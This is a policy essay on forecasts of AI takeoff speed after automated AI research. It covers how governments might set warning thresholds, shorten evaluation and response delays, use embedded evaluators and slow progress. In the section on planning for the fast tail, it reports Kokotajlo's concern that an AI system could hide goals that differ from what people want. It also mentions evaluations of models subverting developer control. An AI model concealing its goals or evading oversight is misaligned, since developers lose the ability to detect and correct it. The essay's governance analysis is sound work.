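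After each doubling of software quality, the simulation multiplies the doubling time by 2^(p(1/r − 1)). It also lowers r a little, so that r reaches zero when the software can't improve any further.

In 57% of runs, AI makes at least three years' worth of progress in one year or less, and in 41% it does so in four months or less. For ten years' worth of progress, the figures are 18% and 12%. Davidson and Houlden round these to 60%, 40%, 20% and 10%, because they think readers should take at most one significant figure seriously.

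A year's worth of progress here means overall AI progress, and they attribute half of it to growing computing power. If computing power is held constant, software must improve six times as fast as before to deliver three years' progress in one. There is therefore a 57% chance that software progress will average at least 6x its previous pace for a year, and a 41% chance that it will average at least 18x for four months.

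Most of that speed comes from the initial jump, which raises the pace to 8x on the first day. With the median values of p and r, each doubling then takes about 97% as long as the one before, compared with 76% in Chan and colleagues' central case. The published range implies that the jump alone exceeds 3x in 85% of runs and 10x in 42%. In those runs there is no time between full automation and the endpoint, so a planner would have to count from an earlier milestone. Davidson and Houlden's main conclusions stayed the same in a version where the pace rises gradually before full automation.

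The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group that wrote the scenario AI 2027, does start earlier. It counts from an "automated coder", which can replace a company's entire coding staff, to superintelligence. A superintelligent system is one that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional. To get there, AI also has to acquire research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. Unlike Davidson and Houlden's model, this one allows computing power to grow.

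Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, used the model to calculate a 26% chance that this takes less than a year and a 43% chance that it takes less than three. He raised the figures to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, hardware production and the wider economy. He also thought companies might move into research that needs less computing power.

| Forecast | Starts at | Ends at | Chance |
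|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | Full automation | 3 years of progress made | 60% in a year, 40% in four months |
| Davidson and Houlden | Full automation | 10 years of progress made | 20% in a year, 10% in four months |
| AI Futures model, Lifland's parameters | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 26% in a year, 43% in three |
| Lifland's own view | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 30% in a year, 60% in three |

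Averaging these forecasts would be a mistake because they measure different intervals. An automated coder comes before full automation, and superintelligence comes after any endpoint a government would want to use. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an earlier model of Davidson's put about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI followed within another year. A planner would therefore have up to four years before significantly superhuman AI if they started from the 20% milestone, but only up to a year if they started when AI could do every job.

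### From forecasts to a window

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland gives a median of two years from automated coder to superintelligence and an 80th percentile of ten years or perhaps a bit more. Estimating a fast tail from his figures requires assuming a shape for the distribution. A lognormal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) that passes through his 30% and 60% figures has a median of 25 months and a 10th percentile of 4 months. It fits well in the middle but poorly at the slow end, where it puts the 80th percentile at seven years instead of ten. The fit may be equally poor at the fast end, so the 4 months is only an illustration.

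Subtracting one published median date from another does not reliably give the window, for the same reason that adding the median delays failed. Lifland's median date for an automated coder was about 2032, and his median for AI that matches top human experts at nearly everything was 2035. Subtracting these dates gives a window of about three years, but his median for the time between the two milestones is only about 1.25 years.

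AI Futures Project revised its forecasts twice in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecast arrival of the automated coder one to two years earlier but made the forecast takeoff only slightly faster. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed the takeoff model to include the time a company needs to train each new AI model, which made the forecast takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

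The forecasters then adjusted the results by hand. AI Futures Project reports that Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo both forecast faster takeoffs than the model produced. Brendan Halstead, who joined them for this revision, capped each simulated takeoff at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, with equal probability. In a quarter of simulations he also set a minimum of six months, in case AI research has bottlenecks that the model misses. The forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention. This assumption suits a planner who wants to know how much time there would be if nobody intervened.

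### Choosing a percentile by cost

Suppose a government assumes a window of w months and times its response to be working when the window ends. The response arrives late if the true window is shorter, and each month of lateness does harm Cu. If the true window is longer, it arrives early, and each month does harm Co through restrictions that nobody needed yet.

Now suppose the government considers lengthening w by a month. Let P be the probability that the true window is w months or less. In those cases the extra month makes a late response later still and costs Cu. In the others, it removes a month of needless restrictions and saves Co. The government should stop lengthening the window when the two balance:

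P × Cu = (1 − P) × Co, so P = Co / (Cu + Co)

Stock-control textbooks derive the same rule for a newsvendor who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. If being a month late is as bad as being a month early, the government should plan for the median. If it is nine times as bad, the government should plan for the 10th percentile. The next table applies the rule to the curve fitted to Lifland's figures, with a total delay of nine months.

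| Cost of a late month compared with an early one | Percentile | Window | When the response has to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50th | 25 months | 16 months after the automated coder |
| 3 times | 25th | 10 months | Less than a month after |
| 9 times | 10th | 4 months | 5 months before |
| 19 times | 5th | 2.5 months | 6 to 7 months before |

Because these windows end at superintelligence, a response to an earlier endpoint would have to start sooner than the table shows. Starting before the automated coder arrives also requires a forecast of its arrival date. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. Because forecasts from two colleagues who share a model differ by two years, a fixed date is a poor trigger for the response.

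Nobody has measured Cu or Co. One crude approach is to assume that a month's worth of uncontrolled progress does as much harm as a month's worth of controlled progress does good. A response that arrives a month late at 10x then allows ten months' worth of harm, while one that arrives a month early, when research is still close to its ordinary pace, forgoes about one month's worth of benefit. The ratio of harm to forgone benefit is then roughly the endpoint's speed multiple, so the government should plan for the 25th percentile with a 3x endpoint and the 9th with a 10x endpoint. This assumption is easy to dispute, but people who dispute it have to state what they think each month is worth.

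### When lateness is a single loss

A penalty that grows with each month of delay suits a pause, which still helps if it starts late. A fixed penalty K for any late response better suits a theft of model weights or a permanent loss of control over AI systems, where a response one day late may be as useless as one a year late.

Waiting another month is now dangerous only if the endpoint arrives during that month. Let h be the chance of this, given that it hasn't arrived already. The government should keep waiting while h × K is less than Co, and the best window is the one at which

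h = Co / K

The rule no longer gives a fixed percentile, because h depends on the shape of the whole distribution. In an invented case, the window is equally likely to have any length up to 24 months. If the loss is as bad as 12 months of unnecessary restrictions, the government should plan for a 12-month window, which is the median. If it is as bad as 18 months of restrictions, the government should plan for a 6-month window. If it is as bad as 24 months or more, the government should have its response in place from the start. The monthly rule never calls for that. In this case, it gives a window of 2.4 months at a ratio of nine to one, and about a week even at 99 to one.

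When there is a long tail of slow takeoffs, the best choice can be either to act almost immediately or never to act. On the curve fitted to Lifland's figures, the chance that the endpoint arrives in the next month never rises above 3.4%. The average window is 68 months, because a few takeoffs last for decades. If the government had to keep its restrictions until the endpoint would otherwise have arrived, it should act within the first few weeks if the loss is worse than about 68 months of restrictions, and otherwise never act.

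This strange result comes from assuming that the government decides once and can't reverse the decision. It could lift the restrictions after a year if progress stayed slow, so acting too early would mean months of unnecessary restrictions instead of decades. If a measure can be reversed, that is a strong reason to adopt it early, so it is worth checking whether it really can be.

### If no explosion comes

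Some forecasts of how long an intelligence explosion would take assume that one happens, while others include the cases in which none does, so the same percentile means different things in the two kinds of forecast.

Davidson and Houlden put the chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump at about 60%. Suppose there is no explosion in the other 40% of cases. If a window is at the unconditional 10th percentile, there is a 10% chance that an explosion happens and is faster than that. Since explosions happen in only 60% of cases, this is the 17th percentile among explosions (10/60). The unconditional median is the 83rd percentile among explosions (50/60), so somebody who plans for it is prepared for only the slowest sixth of explosions.

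An explosion is less likely in the AI Futures model. In 38% of its simulations, each doubling of the speed-up from AI takes less time than the last if only research taste is improving. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. If the probability of an explosion is 38%, the 10th percentile across all outcomes is the 26th percentile among explosions.

However, the pace can pass an endpoint even if it never accelerates after full automation. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, the jump at full automation might be enough to take it past 10x. If their draws are independent, their ranges imply that about 24% of runs have both r below 1 and a jump smaller than 10x. The chance of never reaching a 10x endpoint is then at least 24%, though it could be well below 40%. A planner has to work out the chance of never reaching each endpoint separately.

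The cost rule needs the unconditional distribution, since early restrictions have costs whether or not an explosion would have come. But the probability of an explosion should be updated once an indicator crosses its threshold. Suppose the indicator crosses in 90% of cases that lead to an explosion and 30% of those that don't (both rates are invented). A crossing then raises the probability of an explosion from 60% to 82%, and the 10th percentile of the unconditional distribution corresponds to the 12th percentile among explosions instead of the 17th. An official who gets a high reading should therefore assume a shorter window than the one in last year's plan.

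People who doubt an explosion will happen can use the same rule. The next table compares someone who puts the chance of an explosion at 60% with someone who puts it at 20%.

| Cost of a late month compared with an early one | Percentile among explosions, at a 60% chance | At a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 83rd | Never worth starting |
| 3 times | 42nd | Never worth starting |
| 9 times | 17th | 50th |
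| 99 times | 2nd | 5th |

The two disagree completely about a costly measure, because the doubter would never begin it. They nearly agree about a measure that costs almost nothing if it comes early, so a government can take the cheapest steps before settling whether an explosion is likely.

Some doubters expect a short burst of acceleration rather than none. Davidson and Houlden cite Erdil and Barnett, who are sceptical that a software explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms. At recent rates, that is about a year's worth of overall AI progress. If that progress took a month, the pace would briefly exceed 10x, but the world would end up only a year ahead of schedule. A planner who agrees with Erdil and Barnett should treat being late as much less harmful, even if the pace looks alarming.

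At the other extreme, the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought it plausible that AI could go from human level to superintelligence within days or weeks. No government could measure, report, debate and act in that time. The possibility of such a fast takeoff is a reason to have protections in place beforehand, but it doesn't help in choosing a warning threshold.

### Reasons to plan for the fast tail

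The main argument for planning for a fast takeoff is that a government can relax an early response but may be unable to make up for a late one. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo says he expects safety problems to be hard to correct during a takeoff. An AI system that understands its situation might realise its goals differ from what people want and hide this until it no longer needs to. Developers would then see no failure to learn from. He thinks they might have to stop and start over several times on the way to superintelligence, and that a few months would probably not be enough time.

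A response that takes effect just before the endpoint leaves no time for the safety work it was meant to allow, which gives planners a second reason to respond early. They should account for this by choosing an earlier endpoint. If they also move to a lower percentile for the same reason, they count the time needed for safety work twice.

On AXRP, Lifland says he finds slow takeoffs plausible but less pressing, because people can do something about them later. A government that prepared for a one-year takeoff has nine more years to correct its plans if takeoff lasts ten, while one that prepared for ten years has nothing in place if takeoff lasts one. Preparing for a fast takeoff still has a downside if takeoff is slow, because governments have limited political support and may use it up before they need it.

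Takeoff may also be faster if it comes soon. In 17% of the AI Futures model's simulations, speed-up doublings shorten at least as aggressively as in the group's earlier model for AI 2027. That share rises to 35% among simulations that reach a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly beyond the automated coder, in 2027. A government that sees acceleration next year should therefore not use a distribution that includes takeoffs in the 2040s. Kokotajlo isn't convinced by this correlation. He suspects that a late takeoff could be extremely fast, because the world will have built up vast computing power by then.

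Advocates of fast-tail planning often add that the models may be wrong. Davidson and Houlden say that their model will understate the chance of extreme outcomes in both directions because it assumes smooth trends. It leaves out the possibility that superhuman AI finds a radically better approach, and also that the current approach stops working soon after full automation. Widening a distribution in both directions lowers its 10th percentile but leaves its median roughly unchanged, so uncertainty about the model favours a shorter planning window for anyone who cares most about being late.

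The best-documented error, however, made takeoff look too fast. The AI Futures forecasters didn't account for retraining until 2026, and they say they may have overlooked similar things. Anything else they missed will probably also be a step that takes time, since it is easier to leave a step out of a model than to invent one that doesn't exist. This is a reason to doubt the shortest windows, but it doesn't justify planning for the median, because the forecasters also left out effects that speed takeoff up, such as automated chip production.

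### Reasons to plan for the median

A plan based on the 10th percentile is early nine times out of ten. On the curve fitted to Lifland's figures, the response would be more than 21 months early half the time. Officials who had announced an emergency would have to defend the announcement during that time, and people would be less likely to believe their next warning.

An early warning isn't necessarily false, though, because the endpoint may still arrive. Officials could reduce the damage by saying in advance how often they expect to be early, as weather forecasters do with a 10% chance of rain. This works when the warning leads to an extra evaluation or a request for data, but it is much less convincing when a company has had to stop training its models for two years.

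A pause would also forgo some of AI's benefits, and some of those losses are irreversible too. If a pause delays a medical treatment by a year, people die who would have lived. Kokotajlo replies that even AI frozen at today's capabilities would transform society over the next 20 years about as much as the internet did. He advocates slowing down, so he has reason to emphasise this, but he is right that people could keep using existing models if research halted. The loss is the benefit that better models would have added, which seems modest for a pause of a few months but could be enormous for one of several years.

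Governments may also misuse emergency powers, and each use gives them another chance to do so. Kokotajlo warns that superintelligence would be far more useful in domestic politics than nuclear weapons are, and that the United States might stop being a democracy. A president who could take control of a leading AI company whenever an indicator rose would have a strong incentive to conclude that it had risen. A narrower power to stop training, with an expiry date and court review of the evidence, is much less dangerous. Waiting is risky too, because a government that first reacts at 10x will probably demand broad powers in a hurry, and a frightened legislature will probably grant them.

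An early pause could make the eventual takeoff faster. If companies keep installing chips while research is on hold, they will have more of them when it resumes. Kokotajlo worries that this could happen under an international agreement, and estimates that if the agreement collapsed, the renewed race could have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. His team proposes that countries destroy the data centres built since the agreement if it breaks down. A government that pauses too early, loses support and gives up might therefore have less time to respond than if it had waited.

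### How much of the tail is guesswork?

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody knows where the 10th percentile is. Davidson and Houlden arrive at their median r through a chain of adjustments:

| Adjustment | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Data on the training efficiency of computer vision models | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training run | 4 |
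| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get bigger hardware to find new algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden then set the ends of the range at three times the median and a third of it. Without the fourth and fifth adjustments, r would be well above 1.2 and fast takeoffs would look much more likely. Estimates of the initial speed-up vary as widely. Five researchers asked directly about overall AI progress gave answers from 2x to 20x, while an analysis for AI 2027 arrived at 417x for a more capable system than the one Davidson and Houlden simulate.

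Small judgements also affect the tail. Halstead's six-month minimum applies to a quarter of his simulations and to a slightly shorter interval than Lifland's. If that minimum applied to the curve fitted to Lifland's figures, the 10th percentile would rise from 4.1 to 5.2 months, and the median wouldn't change. A planner can't treat a one-month difference as meaningful when one forecaster's reasonable guess can produce it.

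But the median comes from the same guesses. The model gives a 43% chance of takeoff within three years, while Lifland's own estimate is 60%, which moves the median from above three years to below. His estimate for takeoff within one year differs less from the model's, at 30% rather than 26%. His judgement therefore affected the middle of the distribution more than the fast end. Kokotajlo said in December 2025 that he trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on when the automated coder would arrive, and that he expected little new evidence on takeoff in the following year.

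Forecasts of takeoff speed involve guesswork, which is a good reason not to use extreme percentiles. The 1st percentile depends almost entirely on the curve shape someone chose, while the 10th is at least close to numbers that forecasters have thought about. It makes sense to calculate the threshold from two or three distributions and see whether the decision changes. If a measure is worth starting under all of them, the exact percentile doesn't matter.

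### Different windows for different measures

One middle course is to time reversible, low-harm steps to the fast tail and more disruptive steps to the median. The cost rule supports something close to this because it already gives each measure its own window. A measure that does little harm when it comes early has a low Co and therefore a low percentile.

The percentiles below are judgements about unconditional distributions. The cost of the verification devices and the 20% limit on research computing come from the proposals by Kokotajlo's team that Rodriguez and Cox summarise.

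| Measure | What it costs if it comes too early | Window to plan for |
|---|---|---|
| Extra evaluations and more frequent reports | Staff time and some computing power | 5th percentile |
| A drafted emergency order with a tested legal basis | Lawyers' time | 5th percentile |
| Stronger protection for model weights | Slower and more expensive engineering | 5th to 10th percentile |
| Devices in data centres that let other countries verify an agreement | 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre | 10th percentile |
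| A limit of 20% on the share of computing power used for R&D | Slower research, though customers keep their service | 25th percentile |
| A halt to training the most capable models | Benefits of better models, and political support | 25th percentile to the median |

The costly measures are often also the slowest. A verified international agreement takes between 18 months and more than five years, so a government that times it to the median window of 25 months could still have to start it years before a cheap measure timed to the 5th percentile. Most of that time goes into negotiating and building things, which cost far less than the restrictions. A government can time these preparations to the 5th percentile and postpone only the final decision to restrict research.

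Even then, if takeoff is fast, a halt timed to the median takeoff comes too late, and the government has only its cheap measures. More evaluations and a well-drafted order don't slow AI development by themselves. The costly measures therefore need a second trigger that brings them forward when the evidence points to a fast takeoff.

How quickly the pace rises could provide that trigger. The growth model implies that going from 1.5x to 2x takes 3.2 months on the central estimate but only 1.6 months if r is 1.9. An official who sees the shorter interval should stop planning for the median. But with quarterly tests and a four-month evaluation delay, an official on the faster curve wouldn't get the 2x reading until the true pace was about 12x. If internal logs prompted a test and the result came in four weeks, the true pace would be 2.5x when the reading arrived. A government that can't get readings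 that quickly has to time its costly measures closer to the fast tail from the start, or accept that they will fail in a fast takeoff.

It also has to be able to undo them. Ending a halt to training is legally simple, but the chips that companies installed during the halt would still be there. A halt timed for a fast takeoff should therefore come with a limit on new computing power for AI research. Otherwise, the takeoff that follows could be faster than the one the halt was meant to prevent.

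## What can be done when the delays are longer than the window?

Subtracting the delays sometimes gives a start date that has already passed, or a threshold too low for anyone to measure. This is common for slow responses. The table shows when three responses would have to start in order to take effect by 10x, calculated from the growth model's parameters. The delays used for regulation and for an agreement are the shortest in their ranges.

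| Response | Total delay | Slow takeoff (r = 1.2) | Central estimate (r = 1.39) | Fast takeoff (r = 1.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared emergency order | 9 months | At 2.8x | At 1.7x | 10 days before full automation |
| New regulation | 19 months | At 1.5x | 2 months before full automation | 10 months before |
| Verified international agreement | 25 months | At 1.2x | 8 months before full automation | 16 months before |

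In five of the nine cases, including all three with fast takeoff, the response has to start before full automation.

An overdue date means that this response, with its present delays, would come too late if a government waited for this signal before starting it. Lowering the threshold further won't fix that, because at some point evaluators can't tell acceleration from noise. The government can still make the response faster, slow AI progress down, or begin without waiting for the signal.

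Anthropic's 2x threshold may be a real case of an overdue date. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed this early warning threshold. Anthropic had said in its August report that the work wasn't yet going twice as fast. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) quotes an amendment to Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 10 November, in which the company states that it has now met the threshold. If the July models had crossed it, nearly four months passed before Anthropic said so.

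### Shortening the delays

With a 10x endpoint, the latest workable threshold is 1.4x if the total delay is 12 months and 2.4x if it is six months. Cutting the delay to six months requires finishing an evaluation in four weeks instead of four months and getting the report to an official in 72 hours instead of three months. The two months for an emergency order and the three-month safety margin can stay as they are.

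The higher threshold is also much easier to measure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt so far to measure a company's pace from the inside. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes its main estimate that Anthropic's scores on a capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). With the same proportional uncertainty, a reading of 1.4x would have an interval of 1.1x to 2.1x, so it might reflect only an unusually good year. A reading of 2.4x would have an interval of 1.9x to 3.5x, which is hard to mistake for ordinary progress.

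The comparison is loose, because METR's baseline is Anthropic's earlier progress, while the growth model's is full automation. The uncertainty is also larger than the interval. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how the analysts treat the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x if they include models from other companies.

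When the delay is long, shortening it slightly barely raises the threshold. Cutting it from 12 months to 11 raises the threshold by only 0.1x, while cutting it from seven to six raises it by almost 0.3x. So a government that speeds up only one step may still be relying on a signal too small to detect.

Anthropic's determination suggests another way to save time, which is to let a forecast trigger the warning. According to Zinner's quotation, the company based its determination on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company's policy allows this because the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects a doubled pace. A trigger that accepts a forecast can skip the averaging period and, in principle, give a warning before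 the pace changes. But it will also give more false alarms, and the company that makes the forecast has an interest in the result.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedding outside evaluators in AI companies could shorten both the evaluation delay and the reporting delay, because the evaluators wouldn't have to wait for a release or for the next quarterly summary. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Chan and colleagues point to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors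 at power plants, as an example to follow.

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and that it was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four pilots. Two of the evaluators published their own accounts: Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

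| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitoring systems | METR sets its priorities within the agreed access |
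| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, unpaid |

These subjects are useful, but they don't include the speed of research. As OpenAI has described the pilots, they wouldn't help officials learn any sooner that the pace had doubled.

The assessors' access is also narrower than promised. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more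 staff.

METR's study of Anthropic comes much closer to what a warning threshold needs. It drew on benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing and staffing data, surveys and about 15 interviews. But it took 11 weeks, and METR published it on 5 November, a week or two after the work ended. That is about three times the four weeks in the calculation above. A second round should be faster, since two of Anthropic's researchers spent a lot of time gathering data that the company could now collect continuously. But some of the analysis may be hard to speed up, because METR reports that its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Using standing access to check a few agreed indicators would probably take less time than another investigation from scratch.

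Someone in government also has to receive the result. In Transluce's pilot, the full findings go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can't order a pause at a rival. IFP wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that works with companies on testing AI, at least $84 million a year and the power to advise senior officials directly. An evaluator's call to that office could replace the three-month wait for a summary.

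### Are the evaluators independent enough?

The companies choose and in some cases pay their evaluators, and they set the terms of access. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the company it assesses.

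Publication is also in dispute. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October over evaluators' reports, though Anthropic's position seems to have softened within days. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek to approve the full text.

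Evaluators also depend on employees to tell them where to look. In October, OpenAI fired three people who it said had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, the firings may make other employees slower to speak up.

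METR's work at Anthropic is the best evidence that the arrangement can function anyway. METR takes no payment from the companies, although they give it access and computing credits. Two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, METR concluded that the public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An evaluator afraid of losing access probably would not have criticized the report at that time.

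Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defending the redactions. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. This is a decent argument against publication, but it gives little reason not to tell a government in confidence, since a warning system only needs the number and its supporting evidence to reach one official. METR's full report is about 100 pages long, and Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should subpoena it.

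### Plans, drills and powers in advance

Governments can also shorten the time officials take to decide and act, which better measurement does not affect. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments keep emergency plans for several scenarios of extreme AI progress, including loss of control and geopolitical instability, and run war games that simulate an intelligence explosion. They also want governments to work out procedures with data centre operators for pausing specific AI R&D workloads. Plans and drills shorten deliberation, and being able to pause specific workloads shortens implementation because nobody has to argue about shutting down an entire data centre.

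Chan and colleagues don't estimate how many weeks any of this would save. Officials could get that figure from a drill in which they send a made-up reading of 2x through the real chain, from the evaluator to the company that receives the order, and time each step. The ranges used so far for deliberation come from banking crises, a pandemic and a single export order, so even one serious drill would improve them.

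A law that authorises the order in advance would save the most time. Officials would then only have to check whether its conditions hold, instead of searching for an existing law that might apply. If deciding and acting took two weeks instead of two months, the six-month delay would fall to about four and a half months, and the threshold would rise from 2.4x to about 3x. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation of roughly this kind on 30 November. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the proposal would let regulators block a release, or even training and internal use, if they judged the risks unacceptable.

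An automatic power can be triggered by mistake. METR's estimate for Anthropic falls above or below 2.4x depending on the analysis, so under a rule that halted research at 2.4x, the choice of analysis could decide whether research stopped. Companies would lobby heavily over that choice. A sensible compromise is to automate only the less disruptive steps, such as an immediate demand for data, and to let any halt expire after a few weeks unless officials renew it, so that a false alarm delays research by only a few weeks. Announcing the threshold may also change developers' behaviour, for instance by tempting a company to keep its measured pace just below it.

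Abuse is harder to rule out. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly drafted mechanism could let a government slow research at every company except a favoured one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan. In his view, Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it. He adds that rules designed for companies with large legal teams let the incumbents shut out everyone else.

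Part of the answer is to separate the people who take the measurements from those with the power to act on them. If the evaluators are independent and the law applies the same threshold to every company above a certain capability, a president can't invent an emergency at one firm. A threshold set at the frontier would also leave small companies alone, which partly answers Le Pogam's second complaint. These rules wouldn't stop a government that ignores its own courts, but such a government could already misuse existing laws.

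### Slowing the pace

The subtraction starts from the endpoint, so postponing the endpoint has the same effect as removing delays. Suppose a slowdown before full automation adds a year. On the central estimate, the fastest regulation could then start as late as ten months after full automation instead of two months before it, and the fastest agreement as late as four months after. In a fast takeoff, one extra year is enough for the regulation but not for the agreement, which would need two.

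Governments could gain time by limiting how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period, an option that Chan and colleagues want them to consider. In the growth model, the pace of progress goes from 2x to 10x in 7.6 months. If a rule held the pace at 2x, the same improvement in software would take about 15 months. But the pace in this model depends on how good the software is, so if the rule lapsed after those 15 months, the pace could jump straight to 10x. A government that uses such a limit would therefore need to use the extra time to prepare.

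Amodei proposes limiting the feedback loop instead. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic has since November barred each new frontier model from research on more capable successors for 14 days after training, and Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. During the wait, the company can keep using its older models.

The wait gains the most time when the loop is fastest, which is when every other response is most likely to be late. Under the central parameters, a company that improves its AI researchers every three weeks would reach the 10x pace about 20 months after full automation. A 14-day wait would delay this by a month or two, and a 90-day wait would delay it to about month 29. If each new model takes three months to train, the 90-day wait would move the 10x pace only from about month 30 to month 36. The rule also applies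 whether or not anyone has noticed an acceleration, so it needs no trigger.

A slowdown also takes time to arrange. An international agreement that takes at least 18 months to reach and put into effect can't provide the time needed to negotiate it. One company can act sooner but gains less. Anthropic has postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, which gives it more time with its own models but doesn't slow other companies. According to Mathur, Amodei thinks leading American companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models generally trail by six to 12 months. Freedom Bunker counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November.

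IFP suggests making a slowdown cheaper by moving staff and computing power to safety research or to serving customers instead of leaving them idle. It argues that such "paced" research could still improve AI much faster than it improves today. It also recommends tighter American controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, because a longer lead would give the United States more time to manage the risks. Tighter controls may work, but they could also make China less willing to sign the agreement that a slowdown eventually needs.

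Outsiders would currently have to take much of this on trust. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. It still accepts that the company moved something, because the company had already disclosed the delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The 14-day wait is even harder to check, because it exempts safety work and the company decides what qualifies. IFP's plan to shift resources has the same weakness.

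Embedded evaluators could remove some of the doubt. Someone with access to the computing logs could determine in an afternoon whether a large training run has started, which is far easier than estimating a speed multiple. Sorting safety research from capability research would still take judgement, and a strict rule might have to count doubtful projects as capability research. Verification between rival countries has to rely on the immature tools described earlier, so a domestic slowdown could start years before an international one that both sides trust.

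### Preparing without a trigger

Some measures take so long to build that no warning could come early enough. The remaining option is to start now instead of waiting for a trigger. This removes the delays from evaluation, reporting and deciding whether the signal is real, leaving only the time needed to build the measure. Chan and colleagues urge this for legal, institutional and physical safeguards, which can take years to establish and would come too late if work began only after the dangerous capabilities had arrived.

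Response times can't always be shortened, as defence against biological weapons shows. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient. Making AI research ten times faster wouldn't let people build vaccine factories, secure data centres or satellites ten times as fast.

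Preparation can also make a response fast enough even if it still needs a trigger. The fastest verified agreement has a total delay of 25 months, of which 18 go to negotiating it and putting it into effect. If two governments settled the text and built the inspection equipment beforehand, and could then adopt and apply the agreement in two months, the total would be nine months and the threshold 1.7x. With a four-week evaluation and a 72-hour report as well, the threshold would be 3.9x. As a first step, IFP proposes using the American government's AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare verification measures.

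The explosion may never come, and preparing for it could then waste money and attention. IFP therefore proposes that a measure should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI R&D turns out not to be dangerous. Stronger cybersecurity, better defences against disease and a government office that understands AI easily meet this test. Equipment for verifying an agreement is a riskier investment because the agreement may never be signed, but the equipment would cost little compared with the data centres it would inspect.

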